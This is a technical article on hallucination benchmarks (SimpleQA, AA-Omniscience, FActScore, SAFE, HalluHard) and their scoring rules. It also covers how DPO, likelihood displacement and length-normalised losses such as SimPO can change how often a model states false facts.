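In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions twice, first telling them to say "I don't know" when uncertain, then telling them to make their best guess. The questions came from PopQA and GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The first run shows whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know, and the second measures the knowledge it has retained. If wrong answers become more common in the first run but accuracy holds steady in the second,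 the model is guessing more often but has not lost knowledge. Before training for accuracy, the open model Qwen3-8B gave wrong answers to 60.6% of the questions, averaged over the two sets, even though it was free to decline.

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 questions that GPT-4 models often got wrong. A language model compares each reply with the stored answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted (OpenAI, *Introducing SimpleQA*). This is much easier than judging an open-ended chat because the grader has the right answer. OpenAI estimates that about 3% of the questions are faulty.

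Models with web search have almost reached that limit. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5-thinking scored 95.1% with search. Such a score mostly measures the ability to look things up. To study how training affects a model's memory, the tester has to switch search off. The questions are still hard without it, especially for small models. Google researchers have published SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions, for testing memory.

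### How credit for "I don't know" changes a ranking

Most benchmarks don't use a third grade such as "not attempted". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular ones, including MMLU-Pro, and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade chat answers from 1 to 10, but its grading instructions suggest that saying "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts.

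The choice of scoring rule can reverse how two models rank. Kalai and colleagues give SimpleQA results for two OpenAI models. Of every 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 correctly and 26 incorrectly and declined 52. The older o4-mini answered 24 correctly and 75 incorrectly and declined one. The table shows these results under four scoring rules.

| Scoring rule | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
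|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, as a share of all questions | 22% | 24% |
| Correct answers, as a share of questions attempted | 46% | 24% |
| Correct answers minus wrong answers, per 100 questions | −4 | −51 |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

Only the first rule, which most leaderboards use, ranks o4-mini higher. For every 100 questions, o4-mini gives 2 more correct answers than gpt-5-thinking-mini and 49 more wrong ones, so any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead.

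The rules in the last two rows come from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis. An AI agent writes the questions from reliable texts, and people review them (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). At launch, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

Scores have since risen a great deal. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% of answers correct and a net score of 67, even though this version leaves out questions that had become too easy. The scores don't seem to come from memorising the published questions. When the new version came out in October 2026, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on public and private questions, and they differed by only 0.2 points on average.

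The last row shows what Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate, which is the share of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly that it answers wrongly instead of declining. The net score is correct answers minus wrong ones, so Claude Fable 5.2 must get about 12% of the questions wrong. Since it doesn't answer 21% of them correctly, its hallucination rate is roughly 57%. The lowest rate on the leaderboard is 4%, for a version of Gemini 4, and a very small model, LFM3-1.7B, has one of the lowest at 8%. A model that answers few questions correctly can still have a low rate if it declines most of the others. The rate doesn't measure how often a model's users will read something false.

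Measured abstention also depends on which questions are asked. Fan and colleagues used the same question templates to ask about invented artworks and research papers and about real but obscure ones. Models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and tended to make things up about the obscure ones. They suggest that traces of a real paper in a model's training data make it more likely to guess. If so, a test made only of invented items will overstate how often a model abstains when it doesn't know the answer.

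### Checking a long answer claim by claim

None of these tests covers answers such as biographies or medical explanations, where the model chooses which facts to state. Researchers split such answers into individual claims and check each one. Min and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 with FActScore, and most later methods follow the same steps.

| Method | Claims it checks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
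| FActScore (2023) | Every separate fact, mainly in biographies | Wikipedia |
| SAFE (2024) | Self-contained facts that bear on the question | Google results, with up to five searches per claim |
| VeriScore (2024) | Only claims that evidence could settle, leaving out advice and opinion | Google results |

First, a language model splits the answer into short claims, each of which should make sense by itself. From "Marie Curie, born in Kraków, won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry", it should extract the birthplace and the two prizes. The birthplace is wrong, because Curie was born in Warsaw, so two of the three claims are true and the precision is 67%. If the model also extracts "Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes", which adds nothing, precision rises to 75%. The model can also lose context by extracting a claim like "She won it again in 1911", which can't be checked without knowing what "it"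 is. An answer that mixes up two people with the same name may consist of claims that are each true of one of them, even though the answer as a whole is wrong.

Next, the program looks for evidence, usually by turning each claim into a search query. If it finds nothing relevant, it may count a true claim as unsupported. Fan and colleagues point out that SAFE reads only the snippets on a results page, so it misses anything deep in a document, such as a number in a table. An ambiguous snippet can also make a false claim look supported. These errors are most likely with obscure subjects, where models also make the most mistakes.

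A language model then compares each claim with the evidence, but it may misread a passage or rely on its own memory. Some methods pass a claim only if the evidence supports it, while others pass any claim the evidence doesn't contradict, including one that no page mentions. Two studies can therefore report different hallucination rates for the same answers.

Finally, the program computes the precision. For long answers, Chen, Asai and colleagues define the hallucination rate as 100% minus the precision, so a precision of 80% is a hallucination rate of 20%. For short questions, they define it as the percentage of wrong answers.

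Errors in checking bias measured precision as well as adding noise. Suppose a checker accepts 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If 90% of a model's claims are true, its measured precision is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20%, or 87.5%. If training cuts the true share to 80%, measured precision falls to 80%, so a real fall of 10 points is measured as 7.5. Checking errors can also produce a difference where none exists. If preference optimisation makes a model add more details that are true but hard to find online, its measured precision will fall.

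### How well the checkers agree with people

Min and colleagues reported that their automatic FActScore estimates came within 2 percentage points of scores based on human checking. These scores are averages for each model, so they can match even when many individual verdicts are wrong, as long as the checker wrongly accepts as many claims as it wrongly rejects.

Wei and colleagues compared verdicts from the program SAFE with those of crowdworkers on about 16,000 individual claims and found that they agreed 72% of the time. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. So the crowdworkers were a poor standard, which fits Hosking and colleagues' finding that such workers miss many errors.

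Fan and colleagues used a stricter standard. Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims in ten answers about scientific research, reading the papers themselves. The students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether a source supported the claim. SAFE agreed with their joint verdicts 81.8% of the time, and a new checker that reads full web pages and PDFs agreed 87.9% of the time. The two programs differ by only seven or eight claims, which could be chance. But SAFE disagreed with the students on nearly a fifth of the claims, which is a lot if the effect under study is a few points of precision.

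### Precision and detail

Even with a perfect checker, precision doesn't measure how much an answer tells the reader. Suppose one model writes a biography with 50 claims, of which 40 are true, and another writes one with 10 claims, of which 9 are true. The short biography has higher precision, 90% against 80%, but the long one contains more than four times as many true claims and ten times as many false ones. Which biography is better depends on whether the reader can check the claims.

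*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) points out that the easiest way for a model to reach perfect precision is to state a single true fact. This is a serious problem when developers use a claim checker as a training reward. It also affects ordinary comparisons between methods, because one that shortens answers will seem to make them more accurate. Researchers should therefore report the average number of true claims per answer alongside precision.

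Wei and colleagues proposed a score that combines the two, called F1@K. The tester chooses K, the number of true claims a reader would want. Recall is the number of true claims divided by K, with a maximum of 1, and the score is

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| | Long biography | Short biography |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 40 | 9 |
| False claims | 10 | 1 |
| Precision | 80% | 90% |
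| F1@K with K = 10 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| F1@K with K = 50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

The short biography scores slightly higher than the longer one if the reader wants 10 facts (K = 10) and much lower if the reader wants 50. F1@K therefore depends on a judgement about how long a good answer should be, and the separate counts are easier to interpret.

Counting true claims doesn't show whether they answer the question. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues imagine a model that recites the same Wikipedia article in response to every question. It would score very well on precision and detail, so a full evaluation also needs a measure of relevance. Win rates from chat benchmarks can partly measure this, despite their other faults.

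### Hallucination benchmarks in 2026

Older tests of long answers have become too easy for the best models. The questions in LongFact, which was published with SAFE, are about subjects that the web covers well, and Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models have a hallucination rate of around 1% on them even without web search.

HalluHard, which is meant to be a harder test, has 950 opening questions about law, scientific research, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model asks two follow-up questions in each conversation, and the tested model must cite a source for its factual claims. Outside programming, the checker samples up to five claims from each answer and counts a claim as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it.

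By this definition, Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it. GPT-5.2-thinking's rates were 53.8% and 38.2%. A true claim with the wrong citation also counts as a hallucination, so these figures don't mean that most of what the models wrote was false. Search nearly eliminated citations to wrong or nonexistent sources, but not claims that the cited source didn't support. On research questions, GPT-5.2-thinking with search made the first error in 6.4% of claims and the second in 51.6%.

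Sampling a fixed number of claims reduces the amount of checking but doesn't reward detail, so models can still gain by saying less, although Fan and colleagues argue that it prevents this. Five random claims from the short biography above would still be 90% true on average, and five from the long one 80%. Fan and colleagues' results on legal questions show some sign of this problem, as models that reasoned for longer made more claims and cited more sources, which gave them more chances to make a mistake.

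*HalluWorld* (2026) compares models' statements with a reference model of an artificial world, which removes the need to search the web for evidence. On the 12 hardest settings of its grid test, OpenAI's 2025 model o3 had the lowest average hallucination rate, 15.5%. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, both with reasoning switched on, averaged 17.1% and 17.8%. The researchers picked these settings because many models did badly on them, so the rates are not typical. This kind of test measures how well models keep to the information they are given more than how well they remember facts from pretraining.

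For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI had new models answer real ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error. It measured how often an answer contained any error and how often it repeated the reported one. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures. However, a rate that counts any error penalises long answers. If 99% of a model's claims are true and its errors are independent, 10% of its ten-claim answers will contain an error, compared with 39% of its 50-claim answers. The choice of conversations may also favour the newer model. Earlier models made the reported errors, and if GPT-5.6 Sol was one of them, some conversations were chosen because it had answered them badly.

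## How DPO works and how it can change what a model states as fact

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO's loss from the objective of maximising reward minus a penalty for KL divergence. The derivation shows how DPO could make false statements more common even if the training worked perfectly. In practice, DPO carries a different risk, because it often makes both answers in a pair less likely and answers that nobody compared more likely.

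### The best model under the KL penalty

Written out for a prompt x, the aim is to find the model π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model and the average is over answers y sampled from π. The solution has an exact formula:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref × exp(r/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see that π* is the best model, write the KL divergence as an average of log(π/π_ref) and rearrange. The objective becomes

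β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the second term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at π = π*.

The best model therefore multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose a question has only two possible answers. A plain, true answer has a reference probability of 0.6 and a reward of 1.0. A polished, false one has a reference probability of 0.4 and a reward of 1.2. At β = 0.1, the false answer's factor is e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, times the true answer's. Since 0.4 × 7.4 is 2.96, the false answer's new probability is 2.96 / (2.96 + 0.6), or about 0.83. At β = 0.5, its new probability is about 0.50.

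Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 0.2 means that a judge prefers the false answer only 55% of the time. Yet at β = 0.1, this slight preference turns a model that is right 60% of the time into one that is right 17% of the time. A modest reward for accuracy has just as large an effect. If the judge took 0.3 points off for the error, the false answer's probability would drop to 20%.

In this example, the model has lost no information, and it already gave the false answer often before DPO. Multiplying the reference model's probabilities can't produce an answer to which that model gives zero probability.

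### From the best model to a loss

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging it gives the reward in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible answer. But both answers in a preference pair have the same prompt and therefore the same Z(x), which cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry model and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss:

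loss = −log σ(β × [log (π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log (π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))])

We can check this with the example above. The false answer's log ratio is log(0.83/0.4), or 0.73, and the true answer's is log(0.17/0.6), or about −1.27. The difference is 2.0, and multiplying it by β = 0.1 gives back the reward gap of 0.2.

Each training step raises the chosen answer's log probability and lowers the rejected one's, both with the same weight:

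β × σ(implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of chosen)

An answer's implicit reward is β times its log ratio. All implicit rewards are zero at the start of training, so each pair's weight is half of β. Once the chosen answer's implicit reward is 3 higher than the rejected answer's, the weight is only about 5% of β. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

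However, the weight never reaches zero. If many judges compared the same two answers and 55% preferred the false one, the loss would be lowest at a reward gap of 0.2. But preference datasets usually have only one label per pair, in which case the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for pairs about subjects unknown to the reference model, but the same argument applies to any pair. How far the model moves then depends largely on when the developer stops training. In the example, training on a single label for the false answer would push its probability past 0.83 and towards 1.

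### Why the chosen answer can become less likely

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log ratios, so it can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely. Suppose the chosen answer's log probability falls from −50 to −55 and the rejected answer's falls from −52 to −72. The log ratios are −5 and −20, the gap is 15, and at β = 0.1 the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.20. The loss would be the same if the chosen answer had risen to −45 and the rejected one had fallen to −62.

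Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. In the example, the chosen answer becomes about 150 times less likely. If the answer has 100 tokens and the fall is spread evenly, the typical token's probability drops only from 0.61 to 0.58. But the fall may be uneven, as *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of displacement to a few outlier tokens. If the whole fall landed on one token, such as a year with a probability of 0.6, that probability would drop to 0.004.

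The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because the DPO loss doesn't measure the divergence directly. It compares log probabilities only for the answers in the dataset, and only the difference between them affects the loss.

The reason that the chosen answer falls at all is that the two answers share much of the model's machinery. In *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the researchers work out how fast each log probability changes during training. For DPO, up to a common factor, the rates are

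chosen: a² − ρab

rejected: ρab − b²

Here a and b are the sizes of the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers' log probabilities, and ρ is the cosine similarity between the gradients. If a is 1, b is 1.5 and ρ is 0.8, the chosen answer's log probability changes at a rate of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and the rejected answer's at 1.2 − 2.25 = −1.05. Both fall, but the gap between them grows. If the gradients were the same size, the chosen answer's log probability would rise. Displacement therefore requires the rejected answer to have the larger gradient, which is more likely when that answer is long or when the model gives it a low probability.

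A fall in the chosen answer's probability isn't always bad. If both answers are worse than what the model would normally write, as can happen when they come from a weaker model, even the ideal model π* would make both less likely. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

They showed that the catastrophic kind can occur in a very simple setting. They trained three models with DPO on one prompt at a time. Each prompt asked whether the model agrees with a statement, and the answers were single words. The table shows the chosen word's probability before training and at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts.

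| Model | Training pair | Chosen word's probability | Notable words that gained, apart from variants of the chosen word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |

When the two words had opposite meanings, the probability went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes". When they had similar meanings, some of it went to words with the opposite meaning.

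A toy example shows why. Suppose the model places words on a scale of agreement, with Never at −3, No at −2 and Yes at +2. Training it to prefer No to Never moves it in the direction No minus Never, which is +1. Each word's score changes by its position on the scale, so Never loses 3 points, No loses 2 and Yes gains 2. The model has learned to prefer No to Never, as intended, but it has also become more likely to say Yes. Real models represent each word with thousands of numbers instead of one, but Razin and colleagues prove that the words that gain most are those aligned with the difference between the chosen and rejected words.

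For longer answers, they scored how similar the two answers are in the model's internal representations. When they trained models on sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, the chosen answers' log probability fell most for the pairs with the highest similarity scores and rose for those with the lowest. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict displacement, so two answers that differ only in a date aren't necessarily the pair most likely to cause it. The high-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected answer, which fits the calculation above.

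### Where the lost probability goes

Probabilities add up to 1, so lowering the probability of some answers raises that of others. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) found that much of the lost probability goes to whatever was already most likely under the model, which they call the squeezing effect.

This follows from how models turn scores into probabilities. When a training step pushes one token down, it raises every other token's score in proportion to its own current probability. Suppose a rejected answer gives a composer's birth year as 1848, after it has diverged from the chosen answer. For simplicity, we treat each year as a single token.

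| Year | Before | After one large step against 1848 |
|---|---|---|
| 1841 | 70% | 81% |
| 1843 | 20% | 14% |
| 1845 | 8% | 5% |
| 1848 | 2% | 0.4% |

The model would have written 1848 only 2% of the time, yet lowering that probability raises the probability of 1841 by about 11 percentage points. About nine of those points come from 1843 and 1845, neither of which was the rejected answer. Squeezing is strongest when the rejected token was already unlikely, which is often the case in offline training on answers from other models.

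Ren and Sutherland tested this on small open models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked many kinds of answers, including paraphrases of the chosen and rejected ones. All of these became less likely during DPO. To find out what had become more likely instead, they recorded the log probability of the model's most likely token at every position in each chosen answer. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data.

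The size of the effect varies a great deal. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) report results for models trained on conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. The log probability of the chosen answers fell by 11.9 for the small model Pythia-410M, by 6.2 for Qwen1.5-7B and by only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B. For Pythia-410M, the log probability of its rejected answers fell by 26.4. When Mouiche and Bahi trained LLaMA-7B on UltraFeedback, the chosen answers became more likely.

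### From lost probability to false statements

Squeezing can make a model more or less accurate. The training step in the example makes the model more likely to give 1841 as the composer's birth year, which improves accuracy if that year is right. If the right year is 1843, the chance of a correct answer falls from 20% to 14%. If the model always outputs its most likely token, it gives 1841 both before and after the step, but assigns it a higher probability afterwards. Squeezing would then do harm by hiding the model's uncertainty, which makes wrong answers harder to detect.

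None of the experiments on squeezing described so far tested whether the answers that gained probability were true. Ren and Sutherland offer a hypothetical explanation of hallucination, but it concerns supervised fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned a model to answer one question, the same answer became more likely as a reply to other questions. A model might therefore use facts from an unrelated answer. They suggest that squeezing could explain why models repeat phrases after DPO.

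There is stronger evidence that displacement can reverse a model's behaviour. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals, so the training mostly taught the model to prefer one refusal to another. Facts could conceivably be affected in a similar way when both answers in a pair are correct, but this experiment doesn't demonstrate that. The researchers also point out that DPO usually improves general chat, which suggests that displacement is often harmless there.

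Huang, Li and colleagues ran the most direct test on facts. They trained Mistral-7B with DPO for ten epochs, or passes through the preference data, and tested it on 22,267 short questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. They also trained it with a modified loss that stops widening the gap between two answers once it reaches a ceiling, which is lower when the reference model is uncertain. A confident error is a wrong answer whose tokens have a geometric mean probability of at least 95%.

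| Epoch | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, capped | Confident errors, DPO | Confident errors, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6% | 47.6% | 1,630 | 1,591 |
| 5 | 45.8% | 47.5% | 2,045 | 1,610 |
| 8 | 43.8% | 47.6% | 2,409 | 1,559 |
| 10 | 42.9% | 47.6% | 2,137 | 1,480 |

With this many questions, a fall of 4.7 points is much too large to be sampling error. The cap prevented this fall, which is good evidence that overly wide gaps caused it. But the model made 1,615 confident errors before this training and 1,630 after one epoch, so that much training did almost no harm. Ten epochs is a stress test, and Chen, Wu and colleagues, for example, trained all their models for only one.

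The experiment also doesn't identify the exact mechanism, because a cap would limit likelihood displacement along with every other change that comes from training too long. The effect doesn't appear in every model either. Qwen3-8B's confidence didn't grow uncontrollably under ordinary DPO, and the cap made almost no difference.

Displacement may also have contributed to the higher hallucination rates that *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* reports after ordinary DPO. The paper's explanation, that the preference data favour confident answers, could hold even if every chosen answer became more likely. Researchers could test the two explanations by tracking the probabilities of true and false versions of the same claim during training. Displacement would make false claims more probable even when they appear in no chosen answer. If the preference labels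 are the cause, the false claims that become more probable should resemble those in the chosen answers.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to add an imitation loss, which trains the model to write the chosen answer as in supervised fine-tuning:

total loss = DPO loss − λ × log π(chosen)

The constant λ sets its strength. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, adding it prevented the fall in refusals. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores raised the refusal rate more, but discarding 95% of the data may be too great a loss for general chat. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs, and reports that a method that keeps them did better on Llama-3-8B than DPO with an imitation loss.

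An imitation loss can harm factual accuracy because it trains the model to reproduce every claim in the chosen answer, including any false ones.

Other remedies change how strongly DPO lowers the probability of the rejected answer. Mouiche and Bahi compared several on Pythia-410M. The table shows how much training changed the log probability of the chosen answers and of unrelated answers.

| Method | What it changes | Chosen answers | Unrelated answers |
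|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| Extended fine-tuning | Imitates both answers before DPO | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| DPO-Shift | Weakens the push on all rejected answers | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | Aims for a fixed gap | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Aims for fixed implicit rewards | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO | Weakens the push on rejected answers that are already unlikely | +1.2 | −1.4 |

The methods that set a target or weaken their updates at low probabilities did far better than the rest. Gate-DPO, Mouiche and Bahi's own method, also kept the probability of the chosen answers from falling in all eight combinations of model and dataset they tried. Models trained with gating won every comparison judged by GPT-4 and GPT-5.4, with win rates of 52% to 69%. But these comparisons used only 30 prompts, and none tested factual accuracy.

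Extended fine-tuning can improve chat without preventing the chosen answers from becoming less likely. Ren and Sutherland proposed this remedy to make rejected answers less unlikely when DPO starts. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT rated the resulting model's answers above the ordinary model's 69% of the time, and Claude 3 did so 60% of the time. But in the comparison above, the probability of the chosen answers fell as much as under plain DPO.

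Chen, Wu and colleagues instead rebalance the two pushes during training, so that the answer with the larger gradient doesn't dominate. With Mistral-7B, the average over six benchmarks was 36.4 with their method and 24.3 with ordinary DPO. This gain may not reflect recovered knowledge. The ordinary DPO model scored 22.7% on ARC, a mostly four-option science test on which guessing scores about 25%, yet it solved as many school mathematics problems as other models in the study. A faulty run or a scoring problem seems more likely than such selective forgetting. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average rose only from 44.8 to 45.3, and the MMLU-Pro score rose by about its standard error.

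Displacement may matter more when a model describes images. *ACPO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is a primary cause of hallucination in models that take images as input. Two descriptions of the same picture share many correct words, so making the rejected description less likely also makes those words less likely, and the model relies more on what usually appears in such pictures. Their method lowers the rejected answer's probability less strongly once the gap reaches a target. It generally beat DPO and several variants on hallucination tests. This supports their account, but gentler training may also have helped in other ways.

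Preserving the probability of the chosen answers may not protect the model's other abilities. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on preference pairs about company filings, using a length-normalised form of DPO with an imitation loss. The chosen answers' probability stayed almost constant, and at least 96% of the growing gap between chosen and rejected answers came from pushing the rejected ones down. Over eight training runs, the model's accuracy at extracting details from filings fell by a negligible average of 0.6 points, but its accuracy at sorting questions into five categories fell by 30 points. No preference pair covered the sorting task, which required a one-label reply, and most of the chosen answers were long analyses. Yuan didn't train a version without the imitation loss, so including it may have prevented even greater damage.

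## How SimPO and other reference-free or length-normalised objectives differ

Yuan used a version of DPO that divides each answer's log probability by its length, which ordinary DPO doesn't do. SimPO also divides by length, but it drops the reference model too. A developer can make either change without the other, and the two changes affect training differently.

Reference-free objectives save time and memory by not running a reference model during training. Meng and colleagues cut training time by about 20% and memory per processor by about 10% this way. Length-normalised objectives divide an answer's log probability by its length to offset the lower log probabilities of long answers.

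### Six losses

For each answer, let L be its log probability, A its average log probability per token, and G = e^A the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The subscripts c and r denote the chosen and rejected answers, and "ref" marks the same quantity under the reference model. The constant β sets the scale of the comparison, λ is a weight, and γ is SimPO's target margin.

| Method | Reference model | Log probabilities | Loss |
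|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | Summed | −log σ(β[(L_c − L_c,ref) − (L_r − L_r,ref)]) |
| Length-normalised DPO | Yes | Averaged | −log σ(β[(A_c − A_c,ref) − (A_r − A_r,ref)]) |
| CPO | No | Summed | −log σ(β[L_c − L_r]) − λL_c |
| ORPO | No | Averaged | −A_c − λ log σ(log[G_c/(1 − G_c)] − log[G_r/(1 − G_r)]) |
| SimPER | No | Averaged | G_r − G_c |
| SimPO | No | Averaged | −log σ(β[A_c − A_r] − γ) |

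The fifth loss, from *SimPER* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), has no constants to tune. CPO and ORPO each include an imitation loss (−λL_c and −A_c), so they differ from SimPO in more than the two choices. If SimPO does better than CPO, the reason could be the averaging, the margin or the lack of an imitation loss.

### One pair under different losses

Suppose the chosen answer has 100 tokens with an average log probability of −1.0, and the rejected one has 50 tokens with an average of −1.1. The rejected answer's total log probability is 45 higher (−55 against −100), although its average is 0.1 lower.

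CPO compares the answers' summed log-probabilities. At β = 0.1, the preference part of its loss is −log σ(−4.5), or 4.51, a value expected for a pair that the model ranks very badly. To make the two answers equally likely, training has to close a gap of 45 that exists only because one answer is twice as long. Over many pairs with longer chosen answers, this teaches the model to make long text likely, regardless of content.

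DPO also uses sums, but it subtracts the reference model's log probabilities. At the start of training these match the policy's, at −100 and −55, so both log ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69. DPO can also be written as a comparison of sums with a separate margin for each pair, β × (L_c,ref − L_r,ref). Here that margin is −4.5, which exactly offsets the difference in length. The reference model thus corrects for length without division, and a loss that drops it needs some other correction.

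SimPO compares the averages. With β = 2 and γ = 1, it computes 2 × 0.1 − 1 = −0.8, and the loss is −log σ(−0.8), or 1.17. The loss is high even though the model ranks the pair correctly, because the lead is smaller than the margin. Differentiating the loss shows how hard it pushes on the log probability of each token:

push per token = β × σ(γ − β[A_c − A_r]) / number of tokens in the answer

The middle factor is σ(0.8), or 0.69. Each token of the chosen answer gets an upward push of 2 × 0.69 / 100 = 0.0138, and each token of the rejected answer gets a downward push of 0.0276, twice as large. DPO pushes every token in the pair equally hard, so the longer answer gets twice the total push. Meng and colleagues argue that this lets long answers dominate DPO training.

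SimPER also multiplies each answer's push by its own G, which is 0.37 for the chosen answer and 0.33 for the rejected one. If training drove the rejected answer's average log-probability down to −3, its G would be 0.05 and the push on it would almost stop. SimPO's push weakens only as the gap between the two answers widens, so a low probability for the rejected answer does not by itself weaken it. Xiao and colleagues found that chosen answers lost less probability under SimPER than under SimPO at any of the settings they tried.

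### One wrong date in a long answer

Suppose a rejected answer contains a wrong date, treated here as a single token, and training cuts the date's probability from 61% to 0.25%, so its log probability falls by 5.5. In DPO with β = 0.1, this lowers the answer's implicit reward by 0.55, however long the answer is. In SimPO with β = 2, it lowers the reward by 0.22 if the answer has 50 tokens and by 0.022 if it has 500.

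Lowering the log probability of all 500 tokens by 0.011 would reduce the SimPO reward just as much, so the loss does little to target the date specifically. SimPO likewise reinforces a wrong date in a chosen answer less when the answer is long. Length normalisation therefore weakens both the correction and the teaching of individual facts in long answers. The effect on accuracy depends on whether the chosen answers in the data have more correct dates than the rejected ones.

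However, equal pushes move some tokens more than others. A push changes a token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability, so a date with a probability of 30% moves 70 times as much as a word with a probability of 99%. Names, dates and numbers are often hard to predict, so they tend to move more than the grammatical words around them. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, DPO training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changed most tokens' log probabilities by less than 2.5, but the token that fell furthest in each answer typically fell by about 10, which made it some 22,000 times less likely.

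When two answers begin with the same words, as answers from one model often do, DPO's upward and downward pushes on the shared opening cancel exactly, but SimPO's cancel only if the answers are equally long. In the example above, SimPO would push each token of a shared opening up by 0.0138 and down by 0.0276, a net push of 0.0138 down. If both answers opened by correctly stating where Marie Curie was born, training on this pair would make that statement less likely. If the rejected answer were the longer one, training would make the statement more likely.

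### What the margin does

With β = 2 and γ = 1, SimPO's target is a gap of γ/β = 0.5 between the average per-token log probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. At that target, a typical token in the chosen answer is 1.65 times as likely as one in the rejected answer. The loss keeps falling as the gap widens further, but each pair's gradient weight is then below half its maximum.

The best target margin in the main experiments by Meng and colleagues ranged from 0.12 for Mistral-7B-Instruct to 0.8 for Mistral-Base, a Mistral-7B model that they had fine-tuned on public conversations. When they raised the margin, the model ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate rose and then fell. Larger margins also made the chosen answers less likely. Meng and colleagues suspect a trade-off between separating good answers from bad ones and keeping the model's probabilities well calibrated.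 Poor calibration would matter for factual accuracy because deciding when to abstain requires a reasonable estimate of how likely an answer is to be right.

### Testing the two choices separately

Meng and colleagues removed length normalisation and the margin from SimPO one at a time, and later added each to DPO. Together, these runs are close to a complete test of the two choices. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Before preference training, these were 8.4% for Mistral-Base and 17.1% for Mistral-Instruct.

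| Reference model | Log probabilities | Margin | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (DPO) | Summed | No | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| Yes | Summed | Yes | 15.2% | 23.0% |
| Yes | Averaged | No | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| No | Summed | Yes | 11.9% | 19.1% |
| No | Averaged | No | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| No (SimPO) | Averaged | Yes | 21.5% | 32.1% |

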